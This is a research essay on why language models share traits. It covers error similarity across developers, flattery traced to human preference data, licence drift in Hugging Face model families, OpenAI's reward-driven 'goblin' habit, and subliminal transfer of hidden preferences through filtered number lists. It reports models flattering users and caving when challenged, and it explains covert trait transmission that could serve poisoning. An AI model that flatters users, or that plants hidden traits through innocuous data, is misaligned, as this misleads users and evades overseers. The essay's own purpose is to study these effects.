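Almost perfect agreement over thousands of questions is harder to explain by tempting wrong options. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both got about 22% of the test wrong, and they chose the same option on 99.87% of those questions, differing on roughly four out of 3,100. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Two Llama models known to be related agreed on 97%. Hidden common descent would explain the agreement, but so could a mix-up in the leaderboard's records, and the answers alone aren't enough to tell which it was.

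Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reduced the influence of descent by comparing models only with models from other developers. Their measure corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces:

**similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)**

Suppose two models both give the correct option a probability of 60% on average, on questions with ten options. By chance, they agree on the correct option 36% of the time and on a wrong one 1.8% of the time, or 37.8% in total. If they actually agree 50% of the time, their similarity is (0.5 − 0.378)/(1 − 0.378), or about 0.2.

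Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and found that models in the more accurate groups were more similar. Question difficulty did not seem to explain the trend, which appeared on both easy and hard questions. A different measure, based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, was noisy and showed no trend. The correction for chance again treats all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen.

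Models may be converging as they improve, as some have suggested from these results, but both studies compared more and less accurate models instead of following families over time. Benchmarks reward correct answers, not any particular wrong one, so selecting models by benchmark score could spread shared mistakes only if those mistakes accompany whatever makes models accurate.

### Flattery and shared preference data

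Researchers have directly examined one possible common cause of flattery, the human ratings used in training. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five praised a text more if the user claimed to like it. When users questioned an answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%, while GPT-4 was the most robust.

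All of these assistants had learned from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset HH-RLHF, in which people had chosen the better of two answers. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of people's choices. But any single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points, and truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. When the researchers optimised answers more strongly for a model of such preferences, some forms of flattery increased and others decreased.

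*From Preference Data to Personalization* repeats the measurement on three datasets and separates valid claims by users from invalid ones. Ties were the most common result in every dataset. The gap below is how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, wrong moral or interpersonal claims |
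|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to an open website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

A preference for agreement is therefore not universal among human raters, and much of it is for agreeing with claims that deserve agreement. Training can still amplify a small preference. In HH-RLHF, people chose the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. If a reward model learned the logarithm of these odds, agreeable answers would score about 0.35 points higher. With the training strength β at 4, a 10% share of agreeable answers would then rise to 31%. With the odds in Community Alignment, it would rise only to 14%. These rough figures ignore ties and differences between kinds of claim, but they suggest a way to test whether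 ratings are the main cause of flattery. If they are, companies that use ratings like those in HH-RLHF should end up with more flattering assistants than companies that use ratings like those in Community Alignment.

Companies can also create the same pressure without sharing any ratings. Developers increasingly use language models to judge answers against written criteria during training. In the same paper, a small Llama model trained under criteria that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy showed 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than one trained under criteria that suppressed them. The researchers picked these values because they seemed likely to reward flattery, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Still, if several companies ask their judges to reward empathy, their assistants could all become somewhat more flattering. Product features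 can have a similar effect without training. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average.

### Comparisons that narrow the causes

Comparing assistants with their base models, the versions from before post-training, can help explain a shared trait. If the base models lack the trait, the cause lies in post-training, in the choice among trained candidates or in borrowed answers used for fine-tuning.

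Much of the similarity in the content of open-ended answers seems to arise before fine-tuning. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned models on controlled sets of examples and found that this could reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it. They also found that prompts alone could make base models converge in much the same way as assistants.

Models from different developers may make more similar mistakes after instruction tuning. Goel and colleagues compared the mistakes of a Falcon3 model with those of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The similarity to Llama was 0.042 for the base models and 0.173 for the instruction-tuned versions, and the similarity to Mistral was 0.024 and 0.158. The instruction-tuned Falcon3 model's mistakes were also more like those of Llama and Mistral than like those of a second Falcon3 model built on Mamba, a different network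 design (0.111). Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have used similar instruction data, but did not test this.

Similarity between base models can't show whether a trait came from learning biases, shared data or borrowing from chatbots. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a growing share of web text has come from chatbots, so a company that only collects web pages may train on a rival's answers without meaning to. Comparing base models trained on data from before and after the release would help. If the models with older data share the trait just as strongly, borrowing from chatbots did not cause it. The comparison would need to match models for accuracy, since newer models are usually more accurate and more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Nobody seems to have done this comparison for open-ended answers. The newer models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested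 repeated themselves about as much as those in the original study, but both groups came after ChatGPT.

Comparing families with different training data can also provide evidence, but existing families differ in too many other ways. Davey and colleagues found that the OLMo 2 and Mistral models gave more varied answers than the others, and they speculate that developers had steered these models less during post-training. Differences in data or size could also explain it. A small controlled experiment would give clearer evidence. Researchers could remove every comparison of time to a river from a training corpus, train one model on it and another on the full corpus, and ask both for metaphors about time. If only the second compared time to a river, shared data would be the better explanation. If both did, the first model would have arrived at the comparison from related expressions, such as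 time flowing or passing by.

Documented distillation offers the best test for borrowing. Researchers could train one student on a known teacher's answers and an otherwise identical student on human answers, then check which of the teacher's habits appear only in the first. They should test habits that vary between families. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scores how close answers from different models are, with values near 1 meaning nearly as close as two answers from one model. The score was 0.905 for meaning, but 0.341 for exact wording and 0.364 for the use of bold and italic type. If the first student puts the same kinds of words in bold as its teacher and the other doesn't, it probably learned that from the teacher. If both students compare time to a river, the first may not have learned that from the teacher.

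## Family trees of open models

Any test for borrowing or common descent requires knowing which models came from which others, and for open models some of this information is public. People who upload a fine-tuned model to Hugging Face can name the model they started from in the "base_model" field. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the platform then infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter (a small set of extra weights for the original), a merge or a quantized copy (the same model with its weights rounded to save memory).

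Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these links in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* to study 1.86 million models, every public model on the platform at the time. They tracked each model's licence, supported languages, task (such as translation or text generation), and model card, the page that documents it. Uploaders or their software enter these labels, and none of them measures behaviour. A model labelled only as English may still answer in French, and the data don't show how often a model flatters its users.

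### Siblings that resemble each other more than their parent

Using only the 191,072 fine-tuning links, Laufer and colleagues first compared the labels of related models, giving more weight to rare terms. Members of a family were more alike than random pairs, and close relatives were generally more alike than distant ones. But two children of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent.

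Random copying errors would make siblings less similar to each other than to their parent. Suppose a model has ten yes-or-no traits, and each child independently changes each trait with a probability of 20%. A child then agrees with its parent on eight traits on average. Two siblings agree on a trait if both kept it or both changed it, which has a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, so they agree on 6.8 traits on average. If every child instead changes the same two traits, each still agrees with its parent on eight, but siblings agree on all ten.

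When two sibling models differ from their parent in the same way, differences in how many children each parent has can't explain it, because both siblings come from the same parent. The shared difference must have arisen during copying, or when people decided which of their fine-tunes to upload. Comparing siblings is therefore a useful test for directed change, and it needs only two generations.

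However, the test requires frequent change as well as a shared direction. If a fraction *u* of children change a trait, always to the same new value, two siblings agree with probability (1 − *u*)² + *u*². This is higher than the probability that a child agrees with its parent, 1 − *u*, only if *u* is above one half. Children had a different licence from their parent 15% of the time and a different task 23% of the time. At a uniform rate of 15%, a child would agree with its parent on the licence 85% of the time, but with a sibling at most 75% of the time. These two traits can help explain the result only if the changes are concentrated in families where most children switch.

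Each fine-tuned model has a tag that names its parent, and its siblings have the same tag, but the parent doesn't. Laufer and colleagues describe these tags as part of the metadata and don't report removing them. If the tags were kept, siblings would look more alike than parent and child even when fine-tuning changed nothing else. The paper found similar patterns in the text of the model cards, but cards produced by the same software also share its standard phrases.

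Large families also dominate the comparison. A parent with two fine-tunes contributes one pair of siblings, while a parent with 500 contributes 124,750. There were about 120 million sibling pairs, so a single model with 5,000 fine-tunes would account for about a tenth of them. The dataset is public, so someone could repeat the comparison without the parent tags and with equal weight for every family. Until then, the sibling result is suggestive evidence of directed change, and the changes in individual labels are better evidence.

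### Which way the labels change

Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of parent and child models along 320,065 links and found a change in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000. They then listed the 20 most common licences in the order that made as many changes as possible run down the list, and 84.26% did. If changes between each pair of licences had been equally common in both directions, even the best order would have captured little more than half.

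Most licences early in the order, such as those of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, restrict what people may do with a model. Most later ones are permissive or require derivatives to keep the same terms. But the permissive MIT licence comes before the Llama 3.3 licence and one that forbids commercial use. Gemma's terms require anyone who shares a derivative to pass on the agreement, yet when its children changed licence, they most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such condition. Laufer and colleagues conclude that pressure towards openness outweighs the threat of legal enforcement.

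Automatically written model cards may explain some of these cases. Unsloth, a popular fine-tuning tool, can write the model card. A Llama fine-tune by the user saucam and a Qwen fine-tune by deveg, *day1-train-model*, have nearly identical cards. Both list Apache 2.0 as the licence and English as the language, and both end with the same sentence about training twice as fast with Unsloth. Llama models have their own licence, so the first card would count as a drift towards openness, although its uploader may never have thought about licences.

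The platform may push in the same direction. The sample metadata in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* also has English and Apache 2.0 filled in, and many programs add metadata automatically when they upload a model. Two cards are too few to tell how many of the 48,000 changes arose this way. To find out, researchers could recount the licences without models that have a tool's tag, such as "unsloth", and check whether the drift shrinks.

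Models' listed languages drift towards English, but the counting method exaggerates the shift. If a parent lists English, French and German and its child lists only English, the method records one change from French to English and another from German to English, although the child has only dropped two languages. The finding may therefore mean little more than that children list fewer languages than their parents and usually keep English. Training on English text may have weakened some models' other languages, but only testing the models would show that.

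A parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivative models have cards with phrases such as "automatically generated". These phrases appear in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters but not in those of merges and quantized copies, so Laufer and colleagues attribute them to fine-tuning software. Task labels also change in a consistent order, roughly from general language processing to more specific uses, and 95% of the changes follow it. We'd expect this if people take a general model and adapt it to a job.

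All of this counts as attraction, but it comes from uploaders' tools, platform defaults and developers' choices, not from the models' learning biases. Hugging Face could probably slow the drift towards English and Apache 2.0 by leaving the language and licence fields blank in its sample, without anyone retraining a model.

### A label that spreads by descent

The vision-language label behaves differently from the licence. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) uses the same dataset to trace vision-language models, which take both images and text. Among fine-tunes with this label, 94.5% had a parent that also had it, and only 4.7% came from a text-generation model. Of the 22,928 recorded fine-tunes of text-generation models, only 50 (0.218%) had the vision-language label.

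Developers built a few vision-language models on purpose, and others fine-tuned those. If attraction were producing the trait within families, text models would repeatedly turn into vision-language models. About 60% of vision-language models have no recorded parent. Among vision-language models fine-tuned from other vision-language models, 28.2% have donut-base as their parent, and 48.9% have one of the three most common parents. With so few founders, the trait's spread depended heavily on how popular those models were, perhaps for reasons unrelated to images.

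Only 65.9% of the fine-tunes made from vision-language models kept that label. At that rate, a rare trait can spread by fine-tuning alone only if models with the trait have, on average, at least 1.5 times as many fine-tunes as models without it. Cebrian doesn't compare how many descendants the two groups have, so selection remains untested. Some of the loss may also be due to missing labels, since *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found a task label on only 49.2% of the models it studied. Missing parent links would likewise inflate the share of models that appear to have no parent.

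### Children, downloads and later generations

To look for selection, we need a measure of fitness, such as the downloads and derivatives that *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses to track the adoption of open models. These two measures can rank models very differently. In the data of Laufer and colleagues, the model with the most children is FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. The most downloaded is a small classifier that detects explicit images, which many people need but few have a reason to build on.

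Downloads and descendants are only weakly related elsewhere too. Jones, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *What do we know about Hugging Face?*, compared them for the 15,000 most downloaded models of October 2023. On their best-fitting line, models with ten times as many downloads had only about 40% more direct descendants. Rankings by downloads also change quickly. Between 2022 and 2024, 2,535 different models appeared in the top 1,000 on at least one of four dates, compared with 1,127 packages on NPM, a large library of ordinary software. A model's fitness by downloads therefore depends a great deal on when it is measured.

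Downloads have other problems as a measure of fitness. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that automated software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses. One program for running models fetches a small Meta model every time its developers run their tests. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted one download per user per day, and in many analyses only downloads from a model's first year. They also had to decide whom to credit for downloads of quantized copies. Three groups that mostly repackage other developers' models received over 22% of recent downloads, so crediting those downloads to the original models could change which traits look successful.

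The direction of a trend can depend on the measure too. Licences become more permissive from parent to child, but Longpre and colleagues found that permissive licences accounted for a smaller share of downloads in 2025 than before. Models with no documented licence accounted for 17% of downloads up to 2022 and 31% in 2025. Both findings can be true, because new models without parents don't inherit a licence, and the most downloaded models needn't resemble typical fine-tunes.

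Counts of a model's derivatives are also hard to interpret. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its Qwen models had more than 300,000 derivatives. A Hugging Face report from the same month, which Constellation Research quotes, counted 151,448 on the platform. The two figures may cover different kinds of derivative. Many derivatives go unused, so Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* counts only those with more than five downloads.

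Uneven record-keeping is a more serious problem for a study of selection. Unsloth's template fills in the parent model's name, but people who upload by hand may forget to. Models popular with Unsloth's users would then seem to have more children than equally popular models whose users upload by hand. Longpre and colleagues had annotators record the ancestry of 2,875 heavily downloaded models because the platform's metadata often lacks it. Those annotations could help estimate how many links are missing.

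Counting later generations would better approximate the long-run fitness in Harris's model, but most lineages are short. Of the 191,072 fine-tunes with a recorded parent, 40,922 also have a recorded grandparent, and only 10,965 have a great-grandparent. A count of children can be misleading. In one family of 147 models, which descends from IBM's Granite 3.1, the base model has 18 children, but only two of them have children of their own.

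### Growth curves and estimated fitness

A young model has few children partly because it is young. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, corrected for age with a formula from research on scientific citations. The number of fine-tunes *t* months after release is

**c(t) = e^(λ · Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1**

where Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The parameters μ and σ set how soon the fine-tunes arrive and over how long a period. Bhandari and colleagues call λ the model's *relative fitness*, because it determines the final total, *e*^λ − 1. A model with a λ of 5 ends up with about 147 fine-tunes, and one with a λ of 7 with about 1,100.

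The formula fitted most models reasonably well, but for a minority it gave a meaningless λ of 100,000 or more. Early forecasts can also be far too high. From 20 days of data, the same method predicted that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion for all models over five years, though they counted more strictly.

The formula usually produces an S-shaped curve, and Laufer and colleagues also found S-shaped growth in the ten largest families. As with the trait curves discussed earlier, this shape is poor evidence of selection. The curves also show only the size of each family, not the share of models with a trait.

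### Regressing descendants on a trait

Apparently no published study has regressed a model's number of descendants on a trait such as its licence, although separate studies contain most of what such an analysis would need. Laufer and colleagues measured traits and the links between models but did not test whether a trait predicts more children. Bhandari and colleagues estimated fitness without relating it to any trait. Jones and colleagues related the number of descendants only to downloads.

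The largest recent study of popularity, *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), also does not measure descendants. It tested 31 features of 66,909 models against downloads and likes, which had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with each other. Popular models had longer model cards, more code examples and more links to papers and GitHub. The study excluded models with fewer than two likes, which removed 93% of those that had passed the earlier filters. That is reasonable for studying popularity, but estimating a selection term also requires data on unpopular models.

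Card length illustrates what such a regression could add. Popular models have longer cards, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) found that the 44.2% of models with a card received 90.5% of downloads. If models with longer cards also have more children, selection raises the average card length while copying lowers it. Suppose two models have cards of 2,000 and 8,000 characters and have one and nine children respectively, each with a card half as long as its parent's. The average falls from 5,000 characters among the parents to 3,700 among the children. Selection adds 2,400 characters and shortening removes 3,700, but comparing each parent with its children measures only the shortening.

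A regression could use this form, for every model *i* on the platform, including those without children:

**log(expected children of *i*) = a + b · traitᵢ + controlsᵢ**

A negative binomial model would suit the data, because it is made for counts in which most values are small and a few are very large. If *b* were 0.2, models with the trait would have *e*^0.2 times as many children as comparable models without it, or about 22% more. The controls would include:

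| Control | What would go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Publisher | A famous company's models attract children whatever they are like |
| Release date | Older models have had more time to gain children |
| Size | Few people have the hardware to fine-tune very large models, so any trait common in small ones looks successful |
| Licence (unless it is the trait) | Some licences limit derivatives |
| Task | People fine-tune text generators and image filters for different reasons |

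To control for publisher, the regression would compare models from the same publisher. In the earlier example with a famous and an unknown publisher, *b* would then correctly be zero. Wu and colleagues' results support this control. Their classifiers generally got worse at recognising popular models when moved from one kind of contributor to another, so what predicts popularity for a company doesn't fully carry over to individual users. To control for release date, researchers could count only the children each model gained in its first twelve months.

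Downloads shouldn't be a control, even though they predict how many children a model has. If a trait attracts users, and some of those users then build on the model, holding downloads constant would remove part of the effect that the regression is meant to measure.

A few models could also determine the result. In Bhandari and colleagues' data, 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of all fine-tunes. If several of the 52 happened to share a licence, that licence would look fit. Researchers should therefore repeat the regression without those models and treat models from one publisher as related observations when calculating the uncertainty. They should also use the label a model had at release, because a publisher can edit it later, perhaps in response to the model's success.

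Most of the data for this regression already exist for licences and languages. To study flattery, somebody would first have to give the same test to thousands of models, including many that nobody has built on. A smaller study could test a random sample of each publisher's parent models, plus some of their children to see whether behaviour passes down as the labels do.

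## Traits that persist in one line of models

Researchers have traced licence and language labels through the family trees of open models. Behaviour is harder to trace, and most of the evidence comes from single lines of models. Suppose a company's assistant has a pet phrase and its next three versions have it too. Selection among released models can't explain this. Either each version inherited the phrase from the one before, through its weights or reused output, or training produced it anew each time.

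If other companies' assistants learned from similar text by similar methods but lack the phrase, then biases that all models share probably didn't produce it, and inheritance becomes more likely. But the company's own training may have some peculiarity, such as an unusual reward, that produces the phrase again in each of its models. Ruling that out requires changing the training and seeing whether the phrase survives.

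Selection requires inheritance, but clear evidence that a trait is inherited doesn't prove that it was selected. A surname can pass down a family for ten generations without affecting how many children anyone has.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in tone. OpenAI checked ChatGPT's verbal habits and found that it used "goblin" 175% more often than before the launch and "gremlin" 52% more often, usually in metaphors.

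The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for the source. Many appeared in answers to users who had chosen "Nerdy", a ChatGPT personality whose system prompt asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

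OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, gave higher scores to the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but creature words also became more common without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers with creature words had risen from 1% to 4%, the share of other answers with them would have risen from about 0.01% to 0.04%.

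The habit lasted partly because OpenAI uses some of the answers its models write during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Answers with goblins earned high rewards, became examples, and made the model more likely to write about goblins again. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

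OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures became rarer. They increased again with GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting but had begun training before OpenAI found the cause.

### The goblins and the four signatures

Mentions of goblins can't have spread by giving some GPT models more successors than others, since each flagship had only one. Answers did compete within a training run, and creature words went together with high rewards, as in the experiments on hitchhiking. OpenAI could check whether "goblin" was only a hitchhiker by replacing it with a plainer word in otherwise identical answers and scoring them again. Lower scores would mean the word itself had raised the reward, while unchanged scores would mean it had merely accompanied a playful style.

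The case follows only one line of models, so it can't show whether models with different starting rates would converge. The rate in that line also hadn't settled, because it rose with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

The habit persisted from one release to the next, but GPT-5.5 could have learned it from the old answers in its fine-tuning data, which would be inheritance, or the faulty reward could still have been part of its training, which would be attraction specific to one company. OpenAI's search of the data supports the first explanation but does not rule out the second. A better test would be a model that OpenAI trained entirely after removing the reward and filtering out creature words. If that model still mentioned goblins unusually often, the habit was probably passed on through the old weights or some less visible feature of the data.

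There is little evidence on whether other model families have the habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post from the time of the discovery, quotes the public leaderboard Arena, which confirmed the trend with a plot of creature words that covered only GPT models. Apparently nobody has published matching counts for Claude, Gemini or Llama. OpenAI instead compared settings within ChatGPT, and argued that a general internet trend would have spread the goblins more evenly across them.

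That argument reasonably explains the increase, but not the habit's origin. Programmers were blaming mischievous creatures for technical trouble long before chatbots existed, and a commenter on the blog post quotes an early Unix manual in which a gnome collects the user's typing. Any model that learned from such text could occasionally mention gremlins. Many model families probably learned from it, but the reward that made the habit more common was specific to OpenAI.

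The same blog post shows how easily a small test can miss a trait. The test took about an hour and was meant to elicit the word "goblin" from five GPT models. When asked for a creature beginning with G and for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" 13 times out of 20, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. In actual ChatGPT use, however, GPT-5.5 used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. Choosing a single word on request is evidently a different trait from using goblins in metaphors.

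In a more open conversation about fantasy, the five models mentioned goblins in only 2 of 50 answers. The author took the results as evidence that the habit was not an artefact of training on human feedback, but OpenAI later traced it to a training reward.

The fall in March could have happened without a change in any model, though it looks like a response to changed incentives. If Nerdy's users had switched to settings that mentioned goblins at the ordinary rate, total mentions would have dropped by about 66% at once. The rise with GPT-5.5 shows that the habit no longer depended on the personality that had encouraged it.

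OpenAI later hid the habit in its coding tool, Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, it instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so counting mentions of goblins in Codex would understate what a successor could inherit.

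### Inheritance through unrelated data

Filtering creature words out of the training data should stop later models from copying them directly, but it may not stop all inheritance, because a model can acquire a trait from data with no mention of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 as *subliminal learning*. In one version of their experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers, then used the rest to train a student, which was a copy of the same model without the instruction. Afterwards the student named cats as its favourite animal more often than before. The effect was reliable with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and it appeared with Qwen2.5-7B for some animals.

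Transfer worked only if the two models had the same base model, or base models that behaved much alike. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason. If the student and teacher start from the same weights, a very small training step towards imitating the teacher's output on any text can't move the student further from the teacher on the measure the teacher was trained to optimise.

Researchers disagree about whether hidden traits pass only between related models, and about whether the effect depends on one method of fine-tuning. If the models had to be related, hidden traits would be ideal markers of descent, because they would persist within a family and not spread to others, even those that trained on the same output.

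Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that a student can pick up a trait from a teacher's numbers only if the two share their starting weights. A cat-loving model might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives, or its numbers might change because of accidental connections in its network. To test which, they added random noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Noise should disrupt meaningful connections and weaken the transfer. Instead, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. If the connections are accidents of one network, a network with different starting weights probably lacks them and can't pick up the trait from the numbers. The results fit this explanation but don't test it, because teacher and student always started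 with identical weights.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied the relationship directly. They used Pythia and OLMo, two series of open models that researchers built for studying training, and fine-tuned teachers to prefer certain animals. Control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how often a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control did, and how much higher the probability was in those successful runs than in the matching control:

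| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
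| Pythia with OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer succeeded more often than chance would explain in every row, so it doesn't strictly require shared starting weights. But it was far stronger within a single model, and in Pythia the strongest transfers between different models often required training the students for so long that their general language ability suffered. Hidden traits could therefore spread between model families, but these results suggest that they mostly stay within one.

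The barrier is lower if the student learns from the teacher's full list of next-word probabilities instead of its text. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's own base did. Much of this transfer wasn't well hidden, though. In one variant of the method, almost nothing passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one when Tang and colleagues left the animals' names out of the calculation.

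A company that trains on a rival's published answers normally sees only text, so its situation is closer to the one in the table. But ordinary prose may transmit more than numbers do. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute subliminal learning to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small adapter. The adapter's *rank* limits how complicated a change it can make. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. A preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank, and the effect disappeared when all the weights were trained. Tang and colleagues did find transfer with all the weights trained, but in a Pythia model many times smaller.

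The studies also disagree about Llama 3.1. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer, but Hadley and Gultepe found that students of instructed teachers named the target animal almost every time. Hadley and Gultepe chose the training settings separately for each model and type of teacher, which may explain the difference. Subliminal learning seems to be real but sensitive to such settings. These experiments mostly concern preferences for animals, so we can't infer from them how much of a commercial assistant's flattery would pass to its successor this way.

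### A preference for owls over ten generations

These experiments stop after one student. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, continued for ten generations. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 90 examples that named the owl, then had it write 30,000 continuations of number lists. They filtered out the answers that contained words and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That copy produced the numbers for the next generation. As in any transmission chain, there was no selection among models. Every successor started from the original weights, so only the numbers could carry the trait.

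The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to 20 test questions about animals. Averaged over three lines, the rate fell to 55.6% in generation one and 21.1% in generation ten. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, so even the last generation had inherited some of the trait.

Vo and colleagues also measured how the teachers' internal activity differed from the original model's as they read questions about animals, and how far each later model had moved in the same direction. To avoid judging a line by its own teacher, they took the direction for each line from the teachers of the other two. By this measure, generation ten had kept about 58% of its teacher's shift in one of the later layers, a much larger share than it had kept of the owl mentions.

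Every generation had trained under Qwen's default system prompt. Without that prompt, the three generation-ten models mentioned no owls in 180 answers, but their internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction on every question. The teachers still mentioned owls in 75–87% of answers without the prompt, so its absence alone doesn't explain why the generation-ten models didn't. Vo and colleagues added each generation-ten model's shift to the activity of the original, unmodified model. With no system prompt, the original model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers. Shifts from a line without the owl preference had no such effect.

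This is a problem for any survey that looks for the lineage signature. Someone who tested generation ten without a system prompt would conclude that the trait had died out. A family that seems to lack a habit may express it only in a setting that nobody tested. Nief and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a single step. A Qwen student trained under the default prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with that prompt and 12.9% without one.

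Vo and colleagues chose two of the three lines because a large share of their teachers' output passed the filter, so the ten-generation result probably overstates how well such traits usually last. Among eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, the share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. One teacher answered mostly in words, which left its student little to learn from, and that line lost the trait. The internal trace followed a curve that would leave 45% of the teacher's shift after 100 generations, but ten generations are too few to tell whether the trait would very slowly disappear or level off permanently.

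The rate of owl mentions fell by about 7% per generation in the second half of the experiment. Selection could still spread a trait that faded this slowly, because the loss would be offset if models with the trait had about 8% more descendants than other models.

Inheritance alone doesn't seem to explain why goblins became more common over several releases. The owl preference weakened at every stage, and Vo and colleagues cite a similar study by Roe and colleagues in which seven traits faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. This suggests that something in OpenAI's training kept adding to what each model inherited, most likely the reward for the Nerdy style.

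### Inferring descent from behaviour

Testing for the lineage signature requires knowing which models belong to the same line, which developers often don't document. In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to infer family relationships from models' answers. They asked 305 models 600 questions from six benchmarks, converted the answers with an embedding model, and compressed each model's results into one short vector, which they call its DNA. They then arranged the models in a tree with an algorithm that biologists use for species. The tree roughly followed the order in which the models appeared and suggested undocumented relationships.

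Calling this vector DNA is misleading here. An animal's DNA is inherited and helps to cause its traits, whereas the vector is a summary of a model's traits. Wu and colleagues define it so that the distance between two vectors tracks the difference in the models' behaviour, within fixed limits. Two models that behave alike are therefore close relatives on the tree, whatever the reason for the similarity.

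A tree built from models' behaviour can't test whether behaviour follows descent. Suppose that company A's assistants flatter users and company B's don't, until B trains its newest model on A's answers. The new model picks up A's manner, including the flattery, so the tree groups it with A's models. Someone who then maps flattery onto the tree will find it only in A's family and conclude that it was inherited, when a model from B's family borrowed it. Such a tree tends to hide borrowing and shared attractors, the two processes the test is meant to detect.

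Building the tree from some questions and testing the trait with others reduces the problem without removing it. Borrowed answers can change a model's style, mistakes and flattery together, so a tree based on benchmark answers may still group that model with the source of the answers. The tree's agreement with release dates is also ambiguous, because models from the same year probably learned from similar web text whether or not they are related.

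Weights provide more independent evidence. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for disputes over whether one party secretly fine-tuned another's model. The test subtracts the suspected child's weights from the parent's and adds the difference to the weights the parent's training started from, creating a third model that represents what fine-tuning changed. All three models get the same probe questions. If the child came from the parent, the parent's knowledge should equal what the child kept plus what the third model contains.

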